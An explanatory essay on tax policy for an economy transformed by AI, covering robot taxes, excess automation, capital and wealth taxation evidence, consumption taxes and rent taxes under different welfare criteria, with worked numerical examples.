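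A tax on robots is also hard to apply, because someone must decide which machines it covers. World Commerce Review's *Future tax challenges in an AI-driven economy* advises against taxing any specific technology because of this ring-fencing problem. An accounting program that answers customers' questions may replace one firm's clerk and help another's. If the best tax rate is 1% or 2%, the cost of drawing the line could easily exceed the gain. At the 10% that Acemoglu and his co-authors calculate, drawing it might be worthwhile.

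### Whether firms automate more than is good for them

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) give a reason for taxing automation that does not depend on redistribution. When a firm replaces its staff with AI, those workers spend less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose ten firms each pay workers $100 per task for tasks that AI can do for $30 each. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and people spend half of their income on these firms' products. Each automated task then removes 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 of spending from the industry, but the firm that automates it loses only a tenth of that, $3.50. The cost of fitting AI to a task rises steadily, from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest.

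Each firm automates until that cost reaches $70 − $3.50 = $66.50, so it automates 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms agreed to maximise their joint profits, they would stop at $70 − $35 = $35 and automate 35%. Compared with no automation, profits rise by $1.16 per job when each firm decides alone and by $6.13 when they all stop at 35%. Every firm knows this, but none has a reason to cut back on its own. Excess automation is largest where there are many competitors. A monopoly would avoid it because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

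A tax on profits does not change these decisions because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after it. A universal transfer raises spending, but by the same amount however many people any one firm lays off. A payment only to people who had lost their jobs would work differently, because it would replace some of the spending that a layoff removes. In the model, only a tax on each automated task, here $31.50, brings firms down to 35%. A November 2026 revision of the paper makes the more cautious claim that transfers and other remedies need not eliminate the excess.

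Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge outcomes by a weighted sum of workers' income and owners' profits, where the weight can range from entirely on owners to entirely on workers. They stress that even a planner who cares only about profits wants less automation than firms choose. Giving workers more weight strengthens the case for less automation. With the figures above, a planner who valued a dollar equally for workers and owners would allow none.

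That verdict is a reason to be suspicious of the model, and the baseline version's assumptions explain it. Firms produce the same amount whether people or AI do the work, so when spending falls, the price falls. Buyers gain what firms lose on each sale, but the planner counts only incomes and profits, not what the money buys. Owners in the baseline also spend nothing on the industry's goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the excess shrinks but remains when owners do spend there. It could be much smaller, or absent, if the planner also counted the benefit of cheaper goods.

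Firms can also automate too much when displaced workers cannot borrow while they look for new work. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, whose work Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss, show that automation is inefficient in this case because firms ignore the hardship of people who have to cut their spending sharply. The criterion matters a good deal here, because a planner who gives priority to the worse off will put more weight on that hardship.

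### Why the robot tax disappears in the long run

Most of the benefits of a robot tax come early, while many people still hold the jobs at stake, and its harm grows as firms invest less. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) considers only the long run. It models the American economy with taxes on capital income, unskilled wages, robots and consumption, and looks for the rates that maximize welfare in the steady state, where the economy settles after all adjustments. In this model, when robots become more productive, the best tax rates on robots and capital income are both zero, because the long-run damage to investment outweighs the benefits of redistribution.

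In the April 2026 version of *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, welfare is highest when the government cuts the tax on unskilled wages and, above all, the tax on consumption. But if robots can very easily replace unskilled workers, the best consumption tax goes up, and the government gives the revenue to the people who lost their jobs. The July revision keeps the robot tax at zero under its baseline assumptions, but the best tax on capital income becomes small instead of zero.

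Judging a robot tax only by its steady-state effects is a value judgment, because it gives no weight to clerks who lose their jobs this decade, the people the tax is supposed to help. A planner who also counted the transition might want a temporary tax that starts high and then falls. Giving unskilled workers greater priority would also weaken the case for a zero rate, but by less, because a robot tax that shrinks the capital stock eventually lowers their wages and transfers.

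The answer also changes if owners have no say. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, ask what workers would choose by majority vote. In the long run, workers would tax capital more heavily than labour and use the money for a partial basic income. Judging policy by workers' interests rather than everyone's welfare leads to a positive tax on capital, even though the workers know that capital will respond.

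The income tax may also need to change. *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (Kleven and Zidar, 2026) models production as a set of separate tasks, and Bastani and colleagues credit it with showing that automation calls for more progressive taxes on labour. Berger and colleagues' work on employers' power over pay suggests less progressive ones, so a government would have to weigh both effects.

### Steering technology towards workers

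A robot tax discourages the use of machines that already exist. Governments can also influence which machines people invent, for instance by directing research grants towards tools that make nurses more productive rather than software that replaces them. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) treats a robot tax as one application of this broader idea. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that an innovation is better for workers the more it complements labour, the poorer the workers it helps, and the larger labour's share in the cost of the goods concerned.

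They find that as technology lowers the value of labour, steering first becomes more valuable. Past a certain point it becomes less valuable, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. Let a worker and an owner share $100,000 a year, with the owner paying the worker a transfer of $10,000 in every case. Steering can raise the worker's wage by 1% and costs the owner the same number of dollars. Alternatively, the government can raise the transfer by $100, which costs the owner $125 because taxes waste something. The table gives the value of each to a utilitarian with log c, expressed as a percentage rise in one person's consumption:

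| Worker's wage | Worker consumes | Owner consumes | Raise wage by 1% | Raise transfer by $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0 | −0.05% |
| $30,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| $15,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | 0.40% | 0.23% |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $85,000 | 0.27% | 0.52% |
| $1,000 | $11,000 | $89,000 | 0.08% | 0.77% |

At first, falling wages make workers poorer than owners, so each dollar directed to workers does more good. Later, wages are so low that a 1% raise adds very little, only $10 a year on a wage of $1,000, whereas a transfer can be as large as government revenue allows.

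The threshold depends on how well the government can redistribute. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is more valuable when the safety net is less efficient, and raising the cost of transfers in the table has the same effect. If each $100 of transfers cost the owner $250, the wage rise would do more good than the transfer by a wider margin at a wage of $15,000, but the transfer would still do more good at $5,000. Countries that collect taxes badly therefore have the most reason to care about the kind of AI that companies build, but they often have the least influence over it.

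The case for steering also depends on the planner's values. A utilitarian or prioritarian planner sees a benefit in steering as long as workers are poorer than owners. The first question for a maximin planner is whether the worst-off person has a job. If that person is too ill or too old to work, higher pay helps them only through the extra tax it brings in, so this planner will turn to transfers sooner. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that as work loses its economic value, steering will focus less on making people more productive and more on technology that improves their lives directly.

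## Do the three criteria still disagree once wages are gone?

Once nobody earns a wage, the incentive constraint disappears. The surgeon can no longer cut her hours to collect the cleaner's transfer, because neither of them has paid work. Utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin planners disagreed about wage taxes because they would give up different amounts of output to help the poor. If sharing income doesn't reduce output and everyone has the same needs, all three want equal consumption.

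Suppose machines produce $200,000 a year for two people, and one has $120,000 while the other has $80,000. Moving $1,000 from the richer to the poorer raises the poorer person's consumption by 1.25% and lowers the richer person's by 0.83%, so a utilitarian who measures wellbeing by the log of consumption favours the transfer. The same reasoning favours further transfers until both have $100,000. A prioritarian gives the poorer person's gain even more weight but also stops at $100,000, because any further transfer would make the other person the poorer one. A maximin planner raises the lower income until both people have $100,000.

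Korinek and Lockwood reach this result in a model where production no longer uses labour, output is proportional to capital, and people differ only in how much capital they start with. Their utilitarian planner would ideally divide each year's consumption equally among everyone. The other two planners would do the same, though they might disagree about how much to leave for later generations.

The agreement depends on equal needs because the utilitarian planner equalises what an extra dollar adds to each person's wellbeing, while the maximin planner equalises their level of wellbeing. Equal consumption does both only if everyone gets the same wellbeing from the same income. The planners' disagreement over how much to give a disabled person didn't depend on wages, so automation doesn't resolve it.

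### A tax that shrinks what it taxes

Sharing without economic loss also requires a tax that nobody can reduce by changing their behaviour. Korinek and Lockwood's planner comes close by taxing consumption at an extremely high rate, but they expect evasion and administrative costs to limit this in practice. They find that if the consumption tax is capped, the planner should also tax capital income. As with a tax on robots, the first few percentage points do almost no damage, but the damage grows faster than the rate, so at some point the planner stops raising it.

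Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *A Simpler Theory of Optimal Capital Taxation*, give a formula for that point:

t = (1 − G) / (1 − G + e)

This is the formula for a flat tax on wages, except that e now measures how capital income responds when owners keep more of their return, and G weights people by their capital income. The best rate is zero if e is infinite, as it is in the long run in Chamley and Judd's models, where people save only to consume later. Saez and Stantcheva assume that people also value wealth for itself, as something to leave to their children, a business to run or a source of security. A lasting tax then reduces their wealth by only a limited amount.

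Owners' wellbeing depends on more than what they consume. Someone who keeps $1 million invested gives up the chance to spend it now, and Saez and Stantcheva subtract that cost, net of the pleasure of being wealthy, from the owner's wellbeing. The total cost is less than owners' after-tax income because they would supply their first machines for a tiny return and need the full after-tax return only for their last ones. If e is constant, the cost is e/(1 + e) of that income, or a third when e = 0.5.

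### Ten people and their machines

In this illustration, whose figures do not come from Saez and Stantcheva's paper, ten people live entirely on what machines produce. One of them owns all the machines and would receive $1 million a year in capital income with no tax, an average of $100,000 per person across the ten. The government shares the revenue from a flat tax equally among all ten, and e is 0.5. Each person's wellbeing is the log of what they have left after subtracting the cost of supplying capital. For the utilitarian, a rate of 61% works out as follows.

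- The owner keeps 39 cents of each dollar, so capital income shrinks to $1 million × √0.39, or about $624,000.
- The government collects 61% of that, $381,000, and pays each person $38,100.
- The owner keeps $243,600 and bears a cost of $81,200 for supplying the capital. With the transfer, that leaves about $200,500.
- An extra dollar is worth 1/200,500 to the owner and 1/38,100 to each of the others. Scaled so that the average across the ten is 1, the owner's weight is 0.21, and since the owner receives all the capital income, G is also 0.21.
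- The formula gives 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.5), which is 61%, the rate assumed at the start.

Any other tax rate would differ from the one the formula gives. If the government charged 50%, for example, the owner would be richer, G would be 0.14, and the formula would give 63%.

The prioritarian planner (β = 1, with log c) weights a dollar by 1/c² instead of the utilitarian's 1/c, which cuts the owner's weight to 0.05 and raises the tax rate to 65%. For the maximin planner, G is zero because the worst-off own nothing, so the rate is 1/1.5, or 67%. The transfer is $38,100 under the utilitarian planner and $38,500 under the other two. All three transfers are about 38% of what output per person would be without the tax.

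The transfers barely differ because revenue changes little near its peak. Raising the rate from 61% to 67% gives everyone about $400 more, a gain of 1% for the nine people who own nothing, and costs the owner $34,000, or 17%. The utilitarian planner opposes this change and the maximin planner favors it.

The choice matters much more if ownership is broader. Suppose five of the ten own equal shares of the machines, or nine of them do. These are the best rates, with the transfer as a percentage of untaxed output in brackets:

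| Who owns the machines | Utilitarian | Prioritarian | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 61% (38%) | 65% (38%) | 67% (38%) |
| 5 in 10 | 46% (34%) | 55% (37%) | 67% (38%) |
| 9 in 10 | 26% (22%) | 37% (29%) | 67% (38%) |

When one person owns everything, that person is so rich that even the utilitarian gives almost no weight to their losses, which is close to the maximin planner's position. When five people own the machines, each is only about two and a half times as well off as the others under the utilitarian's tax, and G rises to 0.57. With nine owners, the tax takes money from nearly everyone, returns most of it to the same people and shrinks output, all to help one person. The utilitarian accepts a small tax on these terms, while the maximin planner raises it until the transfer stops growing.

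The maximin planner would choose a lower tax rate only if the poorest person owned some capital. If the poorest held a fifth as much as the average person, G would be 0.2 and the maximin rate 62%. If everyone held the same amount, G would be 1 for all three planners and none of them would tax capital. The criteria also converge when ownership is very concentrated, but on a high rate. They disagree most when most people own capital and a few own none.

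### Which case is closest to reality

In American tax data for 2007, according to Saez and Stantcheva, the 1% of people with the most capital income received 63% of it, and the bottom 80% received essentially none. If the remaining 37% is split equally among the 19% in between, the three rates in the example become 60%, 63% and 67%. So at today's concentration the criteria nearly agree. (Capital income in these data includes the profits of small businesses, which partly pay for the owner's work.)

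AI could concentrate ownership further. Growiec and colleagues argue that skills are spread fairly evenly because everyone has exactly one brain, whereas people can accumulate and inherit capital without limit. They expect ownership of AI to be more unequal still, because training the best models is very expensive and a successful model can quickly be copied onto available hardware, so a few firms take most of the market. Bastani and Waldenström write that the effect on inequality is less obvious if workers' pension funds are major shareholders in the leading AI firms. Pension fund ownership would move the economy down the table, towards the cases in which the planner's values matter most. The person with no machines would then be someone who never had a job with a pension.

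A government could also tax only large fortunes. Saez and Stantcheva apply the formula for top earners to capital. They estimate a, which falls as top incomes become more concentrated, at 1.38 for capital income and about 1.6 for labour income. If e is 0.5 for both and the welfare weight at the top is zero, the best top rate is 59% on capital income and 56% on wages. Capital income would have to be about 16% more elastic than wages to justify the same top rate on both.

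Some people would reject the weights used by all three planners. Saez and Stantcheva describe a view on which differences in wealth are fair because they come from choices. On this view, everyone had the same chance to save, so the government has no reason to take from those who saved more. Everyone's weight is the same however much they own, so G is 1 and the best tax on capital is zero.

This view is hard to apply to an economy without wages. Two people on the same salary can choose to save different amounts, but someone with no salary or inherited machines can save only from a transfer. Saez and Stantcheva add that wealth can be a marker of family background, as it would be if Trammell and Patel are right about inherited fortunes. If society gives weight only to people from poor families, G is lower when those people receive less capital income, and the best tax on capital is positive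 even if the planner has no objection to wealth itself.

### When capital responds strongly

The three planners agree closely in the first row of the table partly because e is the same for all of them. If e is 2 instead of 0.5, the maximin rate drops from 67% to 33%, and at that rate capital income shrinks to 44% of its untaxed level. The transfer falls from 38% of untaxed output to 15%.

| Who owns the machines, with e = 2 | Utilitarian | Prioritarian | Maximin |
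|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30% (15%) | 33% (15%) | 33% (15%) |
| 5 in 10 | 22% (13%) | 28% (14%) | 33% (15%) |

Replacing a utilitarian planner with a maximin one raises the transfer by at most 4 points in either of these rows and in the matching rows with e = 0.5. Raising e from 0.5 to 2 lowers the transfer by more than 20 points. A maximin planner facing capital that responds strongly pays the poor less than half as much as a utilitarian facing capital that responds weakly. Even with nine owners, where the choice of planner matters most, that choice changes the transfer by only 16 points.

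### Evidence from wealth taxes

Saez and Stantcheva tried elasticities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 because they found little evidence to choose between them. Most newer estimates come from taxes on wealth instead of on the income from it. Advani and Tarrant point out in *Behavioural responses to a wealth tax* that at a 4% return, a 1% tax on wealth takes a quarter of the income. Many studies report how much taxable wealth rises when people keep 1% more of their wealth. At that return, this means keeping 25% more of the income, so an elasticity of 10 in such a study corresponds to an e of about 0.4.

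The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, which until the late 1980s charged 2.2% a year on wealth above a threshold near the 98th percentile. At a return of 4.4%, the tax took half of the income from wealth above the threshold. In 1989 the government cut the rate to 1% and doubled the threshold for married couples, but not for single people. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen et al., 2019) compares couples who no longer had to pay with single people of similar wealth and with couples in other wealth ranges. After eight years, the reform had raised the couples' taxable wealth by about 19%.

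For the richest 1%, Jakobsen and colleagues used a ceiling on each household's total taxes. Households at the ceiling paid no tax on an extra krone of wealth, so the rate cut gave them no new reason to save. After eight years, the cut had raised the wealth of households below the ceiling by about 31%. Part of that increase would have happened without any change in behaviour, because a lower tax leaves more money to compound. They estimate that this part is about a tenth of the effect for the couples and a fifth for the very wealthy.

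They then fitted a model of saving and bequests to these results and projected that the effects would grow to 30% and 65% after 30 years. The long-run elasticities are 0.77 for the moderately wealthy and 1.15 for the very wealthy, both measured, like e, with respect to the after-tax return. With an elasticity of 0.77, the maximin planner in the example would tax capital income at 56% and pay a transfer equal to 30% of what output would be without the tax. With 1.15, the tax rate would be 47% and the transfer 23%.

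The long-run figures depend on the model, since no data set follows the reform for 30 years. They also mix real saving with evasion, and they leave out people who were not yet wealthy but might have started a business or saved more if they had expected lower taxes. But the Danish data support the assumption that rich people value wealth for itself. Rich people keep accumulating wealth until about age 80, and the average person who ever reached the top 1% is still in the top 2% at 90.

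The right elasticity also depends on how far ahead the government looks, because owners adjust slowly. Saez and Stantcheva average the response over time, giving later years less weight. Suppose the long-run elasticity is 1.15, owners close a fifteenth of the remaining gap each year, and the planner discounts the future by 4% a year. The average elasticity is then 0.72, and the rate that raises the most revenue is 58%, compared with 47% at the long-run elasticity. Saez and Stantcheva are uneasy about using the higher rate, because the extra revenue comes from capital that owners have not yet had time to withdraw. A government that surprised owners this way once would always be tempted to do it again.

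### Why the estimates differ so much

Swiss cantons set their own wealth taxes, so researchers can compare many reforms. Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, found that a cut of one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. To see why, they studied Lucerne, which halved its wealth tax in 2009 while neighbouring Bern made only a small cut. About 24% of the increase in Lucerne's reported wealth came from taxpayers moving in, 21% from rising house prices and at most 6% from extra saving. Roughly the other half was financial wealth reported by existing residents. They had most plausibly been hiding it, since Swiss banks do not report their customers' holdings to the tax office.

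Moving was also the main response in the small Norwegian municipality of Bø, which cut its wealth tax from 0.85% to 0.35% in 2021. Cato Institute's *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (2023) compares Bø to an offshore tax haven and estimates that average taxable wealth rose 66.6% for each percentage point cut from the tax rate. Most of the increase came from wealthy people moving there from elsewhere in Norway. A country with a single national tax rate on capital would not face this response, although it might still lose capital to other countries.

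Swedish estimates are at the other extreme. Seim (2017), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, found elasticities of only 0.09 to 0.27 with respect to the share of wealth people keep. About a third of that response came from people understating what they owned, and Seim found no sign that taxpayers saved less. Seim used bunching, which counts how many taxpayers report wealth just below a point where the tax rate rises. This method mainly picks up misreporting, because people cannot precisely control the value of their houses and shares, and it misses slow changes in saving.

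The Danish estimates depend heavily on the method. For the same tax, bunching gives an elasticity of 0.3, while Advani and Tarrant convert the comparisons between taxpayers into elasticities of 8.9 and 11.3. Brülhart and colleagues convert the same results into 17 and 25. Each rough value of e in the table is the elasticity multiplied by 4%, the assumed return.

| Study | Method | Elasticity to the share of wealth kept | Implied e |
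|---|---|---|---|
| Seim, Sweden | Bunching | 0.09–0.27 | 0.004–0.01 |
| Jakobsen and colleagues, Denmark | Bunching | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Jakobsen and colleagues, Denmark | Comparing taxpayers, 8 years | 9–25 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Brülhart and colleagues, Switzerland | Comparing cantons, 5 years | 43 | 1.7 |

The highest estimate in the studies that Advani and Tarrant reviewed is 800 times the lowest. They set aside the responses that a well-designed tax would prevent, such as moves between regions and unreported bank accounts, and conclude that a 1% wealth tax in Britain would shrink its base by 7–17% within four to eight years. If wealth earns a 4% return, e would be about 0.3 to 0.7 and the maximin rate 60–78%. At an 8% return, the same tax would take a smaller share of the income, so e would be 0.6 to 1.4 and the maximin rate 42–64%.

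Evidence from income taxes gives a similar range. Brülhart and colleagues cite a study by Kleven and Schultz in which capital income responded two to three times as strongly as labour income. If the elasticity of earnings is 0.25, e is between 0.5 and 0.75.

Taxes might even lead some households to save more. In *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, Ring compared Norwegian households on either side of boundaries where the official valuation of homes, and therefore the wealth tax, changed abruptly. Each extra krone of tax raised a household's yearly financial saving by 3.76 kroner. A tax makes people poorer, so those who want to reach a certain level of wealth have to save more.

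### Why AI capital may respond differently

The households Ring studied funded their extra saving mainly by earning more at work. Without wages, they could save more only by consuming less, so their saving would probably rise less and might fall.

The studies also concern households that owned houses, bank deposits and shares, whereas companies own most AI hardware and software. A company responds to taxes by investing less or reporting lower profits, and neither shows up directly in a family's wealth tax return. Swonder and Vergara show that for a tax on companies, the relevant elasticity is that of taxable profits. Profits could respond more strongly than household wealth if firms can shift them between countries, or less strongly if much of the income from AI is rent, meaning income beyond what the owners needed to make the investment.

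Much of the measured response to wealth taxes depends on how easily people can hide their wealth or understate its value, which has little to do with technology. *Taxing wealth*, from Microeconomic Insights, reports that Colombian taxpayers understated assets that nobody else disclosed to the tax office, and that the richest opened more offshore companies when rates rose. AI capital could be easier to tax if its owners hold listed shares through brokers who report to the government, but harder if the leading firms stay private. Swiss tax offices already find closely held companies difficult to value.

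Owners currently pass part of a capital tax on to workers. When owners invest less, workers have fewer machines and their pay falls, while the return on the remaining machines rises. The higher return gives owners a reason to stop withdrawing capital. Saez and Stantcheva show that these effects don't change the best rates if the government can adjust the tax on wages to offset them. In Korinek and Lockwood's economy without labour, there are no workers to pass the tax on to, and the return stays the same however much capital there is. If owners withdraw a tenth of their capital, output therefore drops by a tenth, compared with about 4% at a labour share of 60%.

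In such an economy, the elasticity might also keep growing. Suppose owners spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest. If their after-tax return is 5% a year and the government lowers it by one per cent, to 4.95%, their capital grows 0.05 percentage points more slowly each year. After eight years it is about 0.4% smaller than it would have been, an elasticity of 0.4. The elasticity reaches 1.5 after 30 years and 5 after a century. The eight-year figure is at the low end of the Danish range for the same period. The response in the Danish model levels off at around 1, but eight years of data would not show whether the response of AI capital would do the same.

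## Should the tax fall on AI capital, consumption or rents?

A tax on capital income discourages owners from maintaining and adding to their capital. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a government can raise the same revenue from the same people without this effect by taxing their consumption instead.

### A consumption tax is partly a levy on wealth

Suppose the government adds a tax of 100% to all prices, so that a $10 meal costs $20. Someone with $1 million in savings and a salary of $50,000 can now buy half as much with each. She would be in the same position if the government had left prices alone, taken half of her savings once, and taxed her salary at 50% from then on. Over a lifetime,

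present value of consumption = (existing wealth + present value of wages and transfers) / (1 + t)

where t is the tax added to prices. A constant consumption tax therefore does the same as a wage tax and a one-time levy on existing wealth, both at the rate t/(1 + t). (To switch between the two systems without changing anything else, the government would also have to adjust its transfers for the change in prices and save part of the levy to pay for later transfers.)

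A consumption tax does not penalise saving if it takes the same share whenever people spend. If the tax takes half, someone with $1,000 can buy $500 worth of goods today, or $814 worth after saving the money for ten years at 5%. Waiting multiplies what they can buy by 1.63, as it would with no tax. Under a 50% tax on capital income, waiting would multiply it by only 1.28.

### Why taxing the normal return is dominated

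Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government with a consumption tax should not tax the normal return to capital. Suppose the government starts with a 40% tax on all income. A worker earns $50,000, pays $20,000 in tax and consumes $30,000. An owner with $1 million invested at 5% also receives $50,000 and consumes $30,000. The government then replaces the income tax with a 66.7% tax on consumption. If the worker and the owner spend their whole $50,000, each still gets $30,000 worth of goods and the government still collects $20,000 from each. An extra hour of work buys as much as before, but an extra dollar saved now earns 5% instead of 3%.

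The general proof follows the same steps:

- Set the tax on capital income to zero.
- Raise the consumption tax until its hidden levy on existing wealth takes as much as the capital income tax would have taken from that wealth over time.
- Lower the wage tax until an hour's work buys as much as before.
- Return any extra revenue through transfers.

Everyone can still afford what they consumed before, and anyone who wants to save more can now do so on better terms. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

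Utilitarian and prioritarian planners must approve of a reform that benefits some people and harms nobody, since each adds up measures that rise when anyone gains. A maximin planner cannot object but might be indifferent, because the gains go first to people who save, and the worst-off person may have nothing to save. That person gains only if owners' extra saving leads to more spending later and the government shares the extra tax revenue. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could reject the reform, because owners may become even richer relative to others.

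The proof relies on the strong assumptions that people want to spread their spending over time in the same way, that differences in their earning power stay constant, and that nobody faces a limit on borrowing. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that without these assumptions an equal transfer might not protect everyone. For example, suppose a woman retires with $1 million and spends it evenly over 20 years. If she earns a 5% return, taxed at 40%, she can consume $67,200 a year. If the government replaces that tax with a consumption tax that adds 66.7% to prices, she can consume only $48,100. She would have paid little capital income tax because she planned to run down her savings, but the consumption tax falls on everything she spends.

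People in Korinek and Lockwood's model live forever, so the model has no retirees. Once retirees are included, the reform is no longer a Pareto improvement, and the three criteria can disagree about it. A maximin planner would reject it if the worst-off people were retirees with small savings, unless the government compensated them.

### An economy without wages

When machines produce everything, nobody has wages to tax, so a consumption tax is simply a levy on wealth. If the government shares out the revenue equally, each person consumes

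(own spending before tax) / (1 + t) + average consumption × t / (1 + t)

As t rises, the first term vanishes and everyone's consumption approaches the average. Take the ten people from the earlier example, one of whom owns all the machines and receives $1 million a year. Suppose that the owner reinvests $400,000 of it, which leaves $600,000 for consumption, and that this division doesn't change with the tax:

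| Tax added to prices | Owner consumes | Each of the others consumes | Owner's welfare weight (utilitarian, log c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | $453,000 | $16,400 | 0.04 |
| 100% | $330,000 | $30,000 | 0.10 |
| 900% | $114,000 | $54,000 | 0.50 |
| 9,900% | $65,400 | $59,400 | 0.92 |

Redistribution leaves total consumption at $600,000 in every row, but getting close to equality takes very high tax rates. By Korinek and Lockwood's rough calculation, a 37.5% consumption tax would raise as much as all American taxes do today. In this example, that rate leaves the owner consuming 28 times as much as anyone else.

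If some practical limit holds down the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood's planner also taxes capital income. The higher the limit, the less this second tax is worth. Its first dollar has a social value of (1 − G) / (1 + t), where G is the owner's welfare weight in this example and t is the consumption tax rate. Dividing by 1 + t reflects that a dollar buys less, for both the owner and the recipients, when prices include the consumption tax. With a limit of 100%, a dollar of capital income tax is worth 45 cents to the utilitarian. With a limit of 900%, it is worth 5 cents, so even a small loss of investment would outweigh it. For the maximin planner, who gives the owner no weight, the values are 50 cents and 10 cents. This planner would therefore set a higher tax on capital income, and would still want one at limits where the utilitarian sees almost no benefit.

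The model also assumes that machines earn their return without any effort from their owner. At a tax of 900%, an owner who found a way to make $10,000 more from her investments could buy only $1,000 worth of extra goods, so she might not bother. The disincentive to work would then return for the few people whose decisions still affected output.

### Evasion, home cooking and broken promises

High consumption taxes give people reasons to avoid buying things. Suppose a restaurant meal costs $20, the ingredients cost $8, and cooking takes an hour that someone values at $15. She eats out, because cooking would cost her $23. A 100% tax raises the cost of eating out to $40 and of cooking to $31, so she cooks. Society now uses $23 worth of ingredients and time to make a $20 meal. As with a robot tax, the waste grows roughly with the square of the rate, and people without jobs have more time to cook.

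The usual advice is to tax most goods equally, partly because taxes discourage work, which already keeps them modest. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the case for this advice to weaken as work disappears. A government could put a higher tax on goods used in time-consuming activities, such as cooking ingredients, to discourage home production. It could also, as they suggest, tax easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods that people could buy on the black market. Both changes would fall hardest on poor people if they spend a larger share of their money on the heavily taxed goods. Weinzierl doubts that such refinements are worth the trouble, and expects that a very rich economy could pay for its government with fairly low consumption taxes. Low rates may be enough for schools and pensions, but the table suggests that near-equality would need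 far higher ones.

A bigger problem is that much of the tax's efficiency comes from surprise. If people know that prices will double next January, they will buy cars, furniture and anything else they can store before then. Korinek and Lockwood rule out an open levy on wealth because people would see it as expropriation and because a government might not keep a promise never to repeat it. But they acknowledge that an unexpected rise in the consumption tax is itself a levy on existing wealth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* describes a consumption tax as including an initial capital levy that is "credibly-unrepeated", and the whole case for the tax depends on people believing that the levy won't be repeated.

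If savers expect the rate to rise again, the consumption tax acts as a tax on saving. If the rate rises from 100% to 150% over ten years, money saved at 5% over that period buys only 30% more than at the start, instead of 63% more. This is equivalent to a 46% tax on the annual return. A government that raised the rate in steps towards 900% would therefore discourage saving throughout the increase. To avoid this, it would have to make the whole increase at once, which would make the surprise to savers as large as possible.

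### The dispute about taxing capital for ever

If a government cannot use a high consumption tax, it has to decide whether to tax capital income permanently. Chamley and Judd concluded that the rate should fall to zero in the long run, and that result stood for decades. Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that it does not follow even from Chamley's and Judd's own models.

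Judd's main model has workers, who spend everything they receive, and capitalists, who live on their capital. Straub and Werning assume a planner who cares only about the workers. The best policy depends on how readily capitalists shift spending between years when the return to saving changes. This is measured by the percentage increase in their later spending relative to present spending when that return rises by one per cent.

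If this elasticity is below 1, an announcement that taxes will rise in the distant future makes capitalists feel poorer, so they spend less and save more today. Until the tax arrives, there are more machines, which raises wages and tax revenue. The planner uses this response by promising ever higher taxes, and the rate never returns to zero. In a numerical example with an elasticity of 0.8, the economy takes about 200 years to reach its final state, in which the government takes about 85% of capitalists' wealth every year. If the elasticity is above 1, the planner encourages saving by promising lower taxes, and the rate falls to zero, though this can take centuries.

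Judd assumed in his proof that the economy settles into a steady state with positive consumption for everyone. Chamley dismissed as absurd the possibility that a legal maximum on the tax rate might bind forever. Straub and Werning prove that it can bind forever if the elasticity is below 1 and government debt is high enough. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, likewise traces the zero result to an implicit assumption about how saving responds to taxes. Saez and Stantcheva instead find a positive rate in a model where savers value wealth for its own sake.

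Straub and Werning's high taxes would not reliably help the poor, though. In the case with an elasticity below 1, workers' consumption eventually falls towards zero, and the planner accepts this because it discounts the distant future. A maximin planner who counted future workers as well as present ones would never choose that path. The policy also works partly by raising wages, so it would do less good in an economy without workers, where the extra tax revenue would be the only benefit.

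None of this contradicts Korinek and Lockwood's proof, which relies on a consumption tax that imitates a levy on wealth. Straub and Werning do not allow such taxes. Judd later argued against taxing capital income because it affects saving in the same way as a consumption tax that rises for ever. Straub and Werning show that this equivalence is not enough to rule out prolonging the capital tax, because the harm from doing so stays limited when there is a maximum rate.

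### Taxes on rents

A tax on rents avoids the dilemma, because owners would have made the same investment for less. Suppose a data centre pays $10,000 a year to rent a plot of land next to a power station. If the government takes half of that, the land is still there and the data centre still needs it.

A tax on a fixed asset such as land does not reduce output, so every dollar it takes from a rich owner reaches someone else, and utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin planners would all support it. Korinek and Lockwood's utilitarian planner raises the tax until people who own more of the asset no longer have lower welfare weights on average. A prioritarian would use the same test with different weights. A maximin planner would raise the tax as long as the worst-off person owned less than an average share of the asset. The three could disagree only if many owners were poor, such as pensioners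 with tiny incomes and houses on valuable land.

One difficulty with rent taxes, as with the consumption tax, is that they reduce the value of wealth people already hold. If investors want a 5% return, the plot next to the power station sells for $200,000 before the 50% tax and $100,000 after it. The whole loss falls on whoever owns the land when the tax is announced, even someone who spent their life savings on it the week before.

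A tax on land alone would not raise much. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate by Trammell and Patel that natural resources account for less than 5% of income. Korinek and Lockwood list other assets that could become more valuable in an AI economy, including radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate. Factories can make more chips, however, so in a competitive market chip owners earn only a normal return. But a chip designer without close rivals can charge far more than its costs, and this monopoly profit is a rent.

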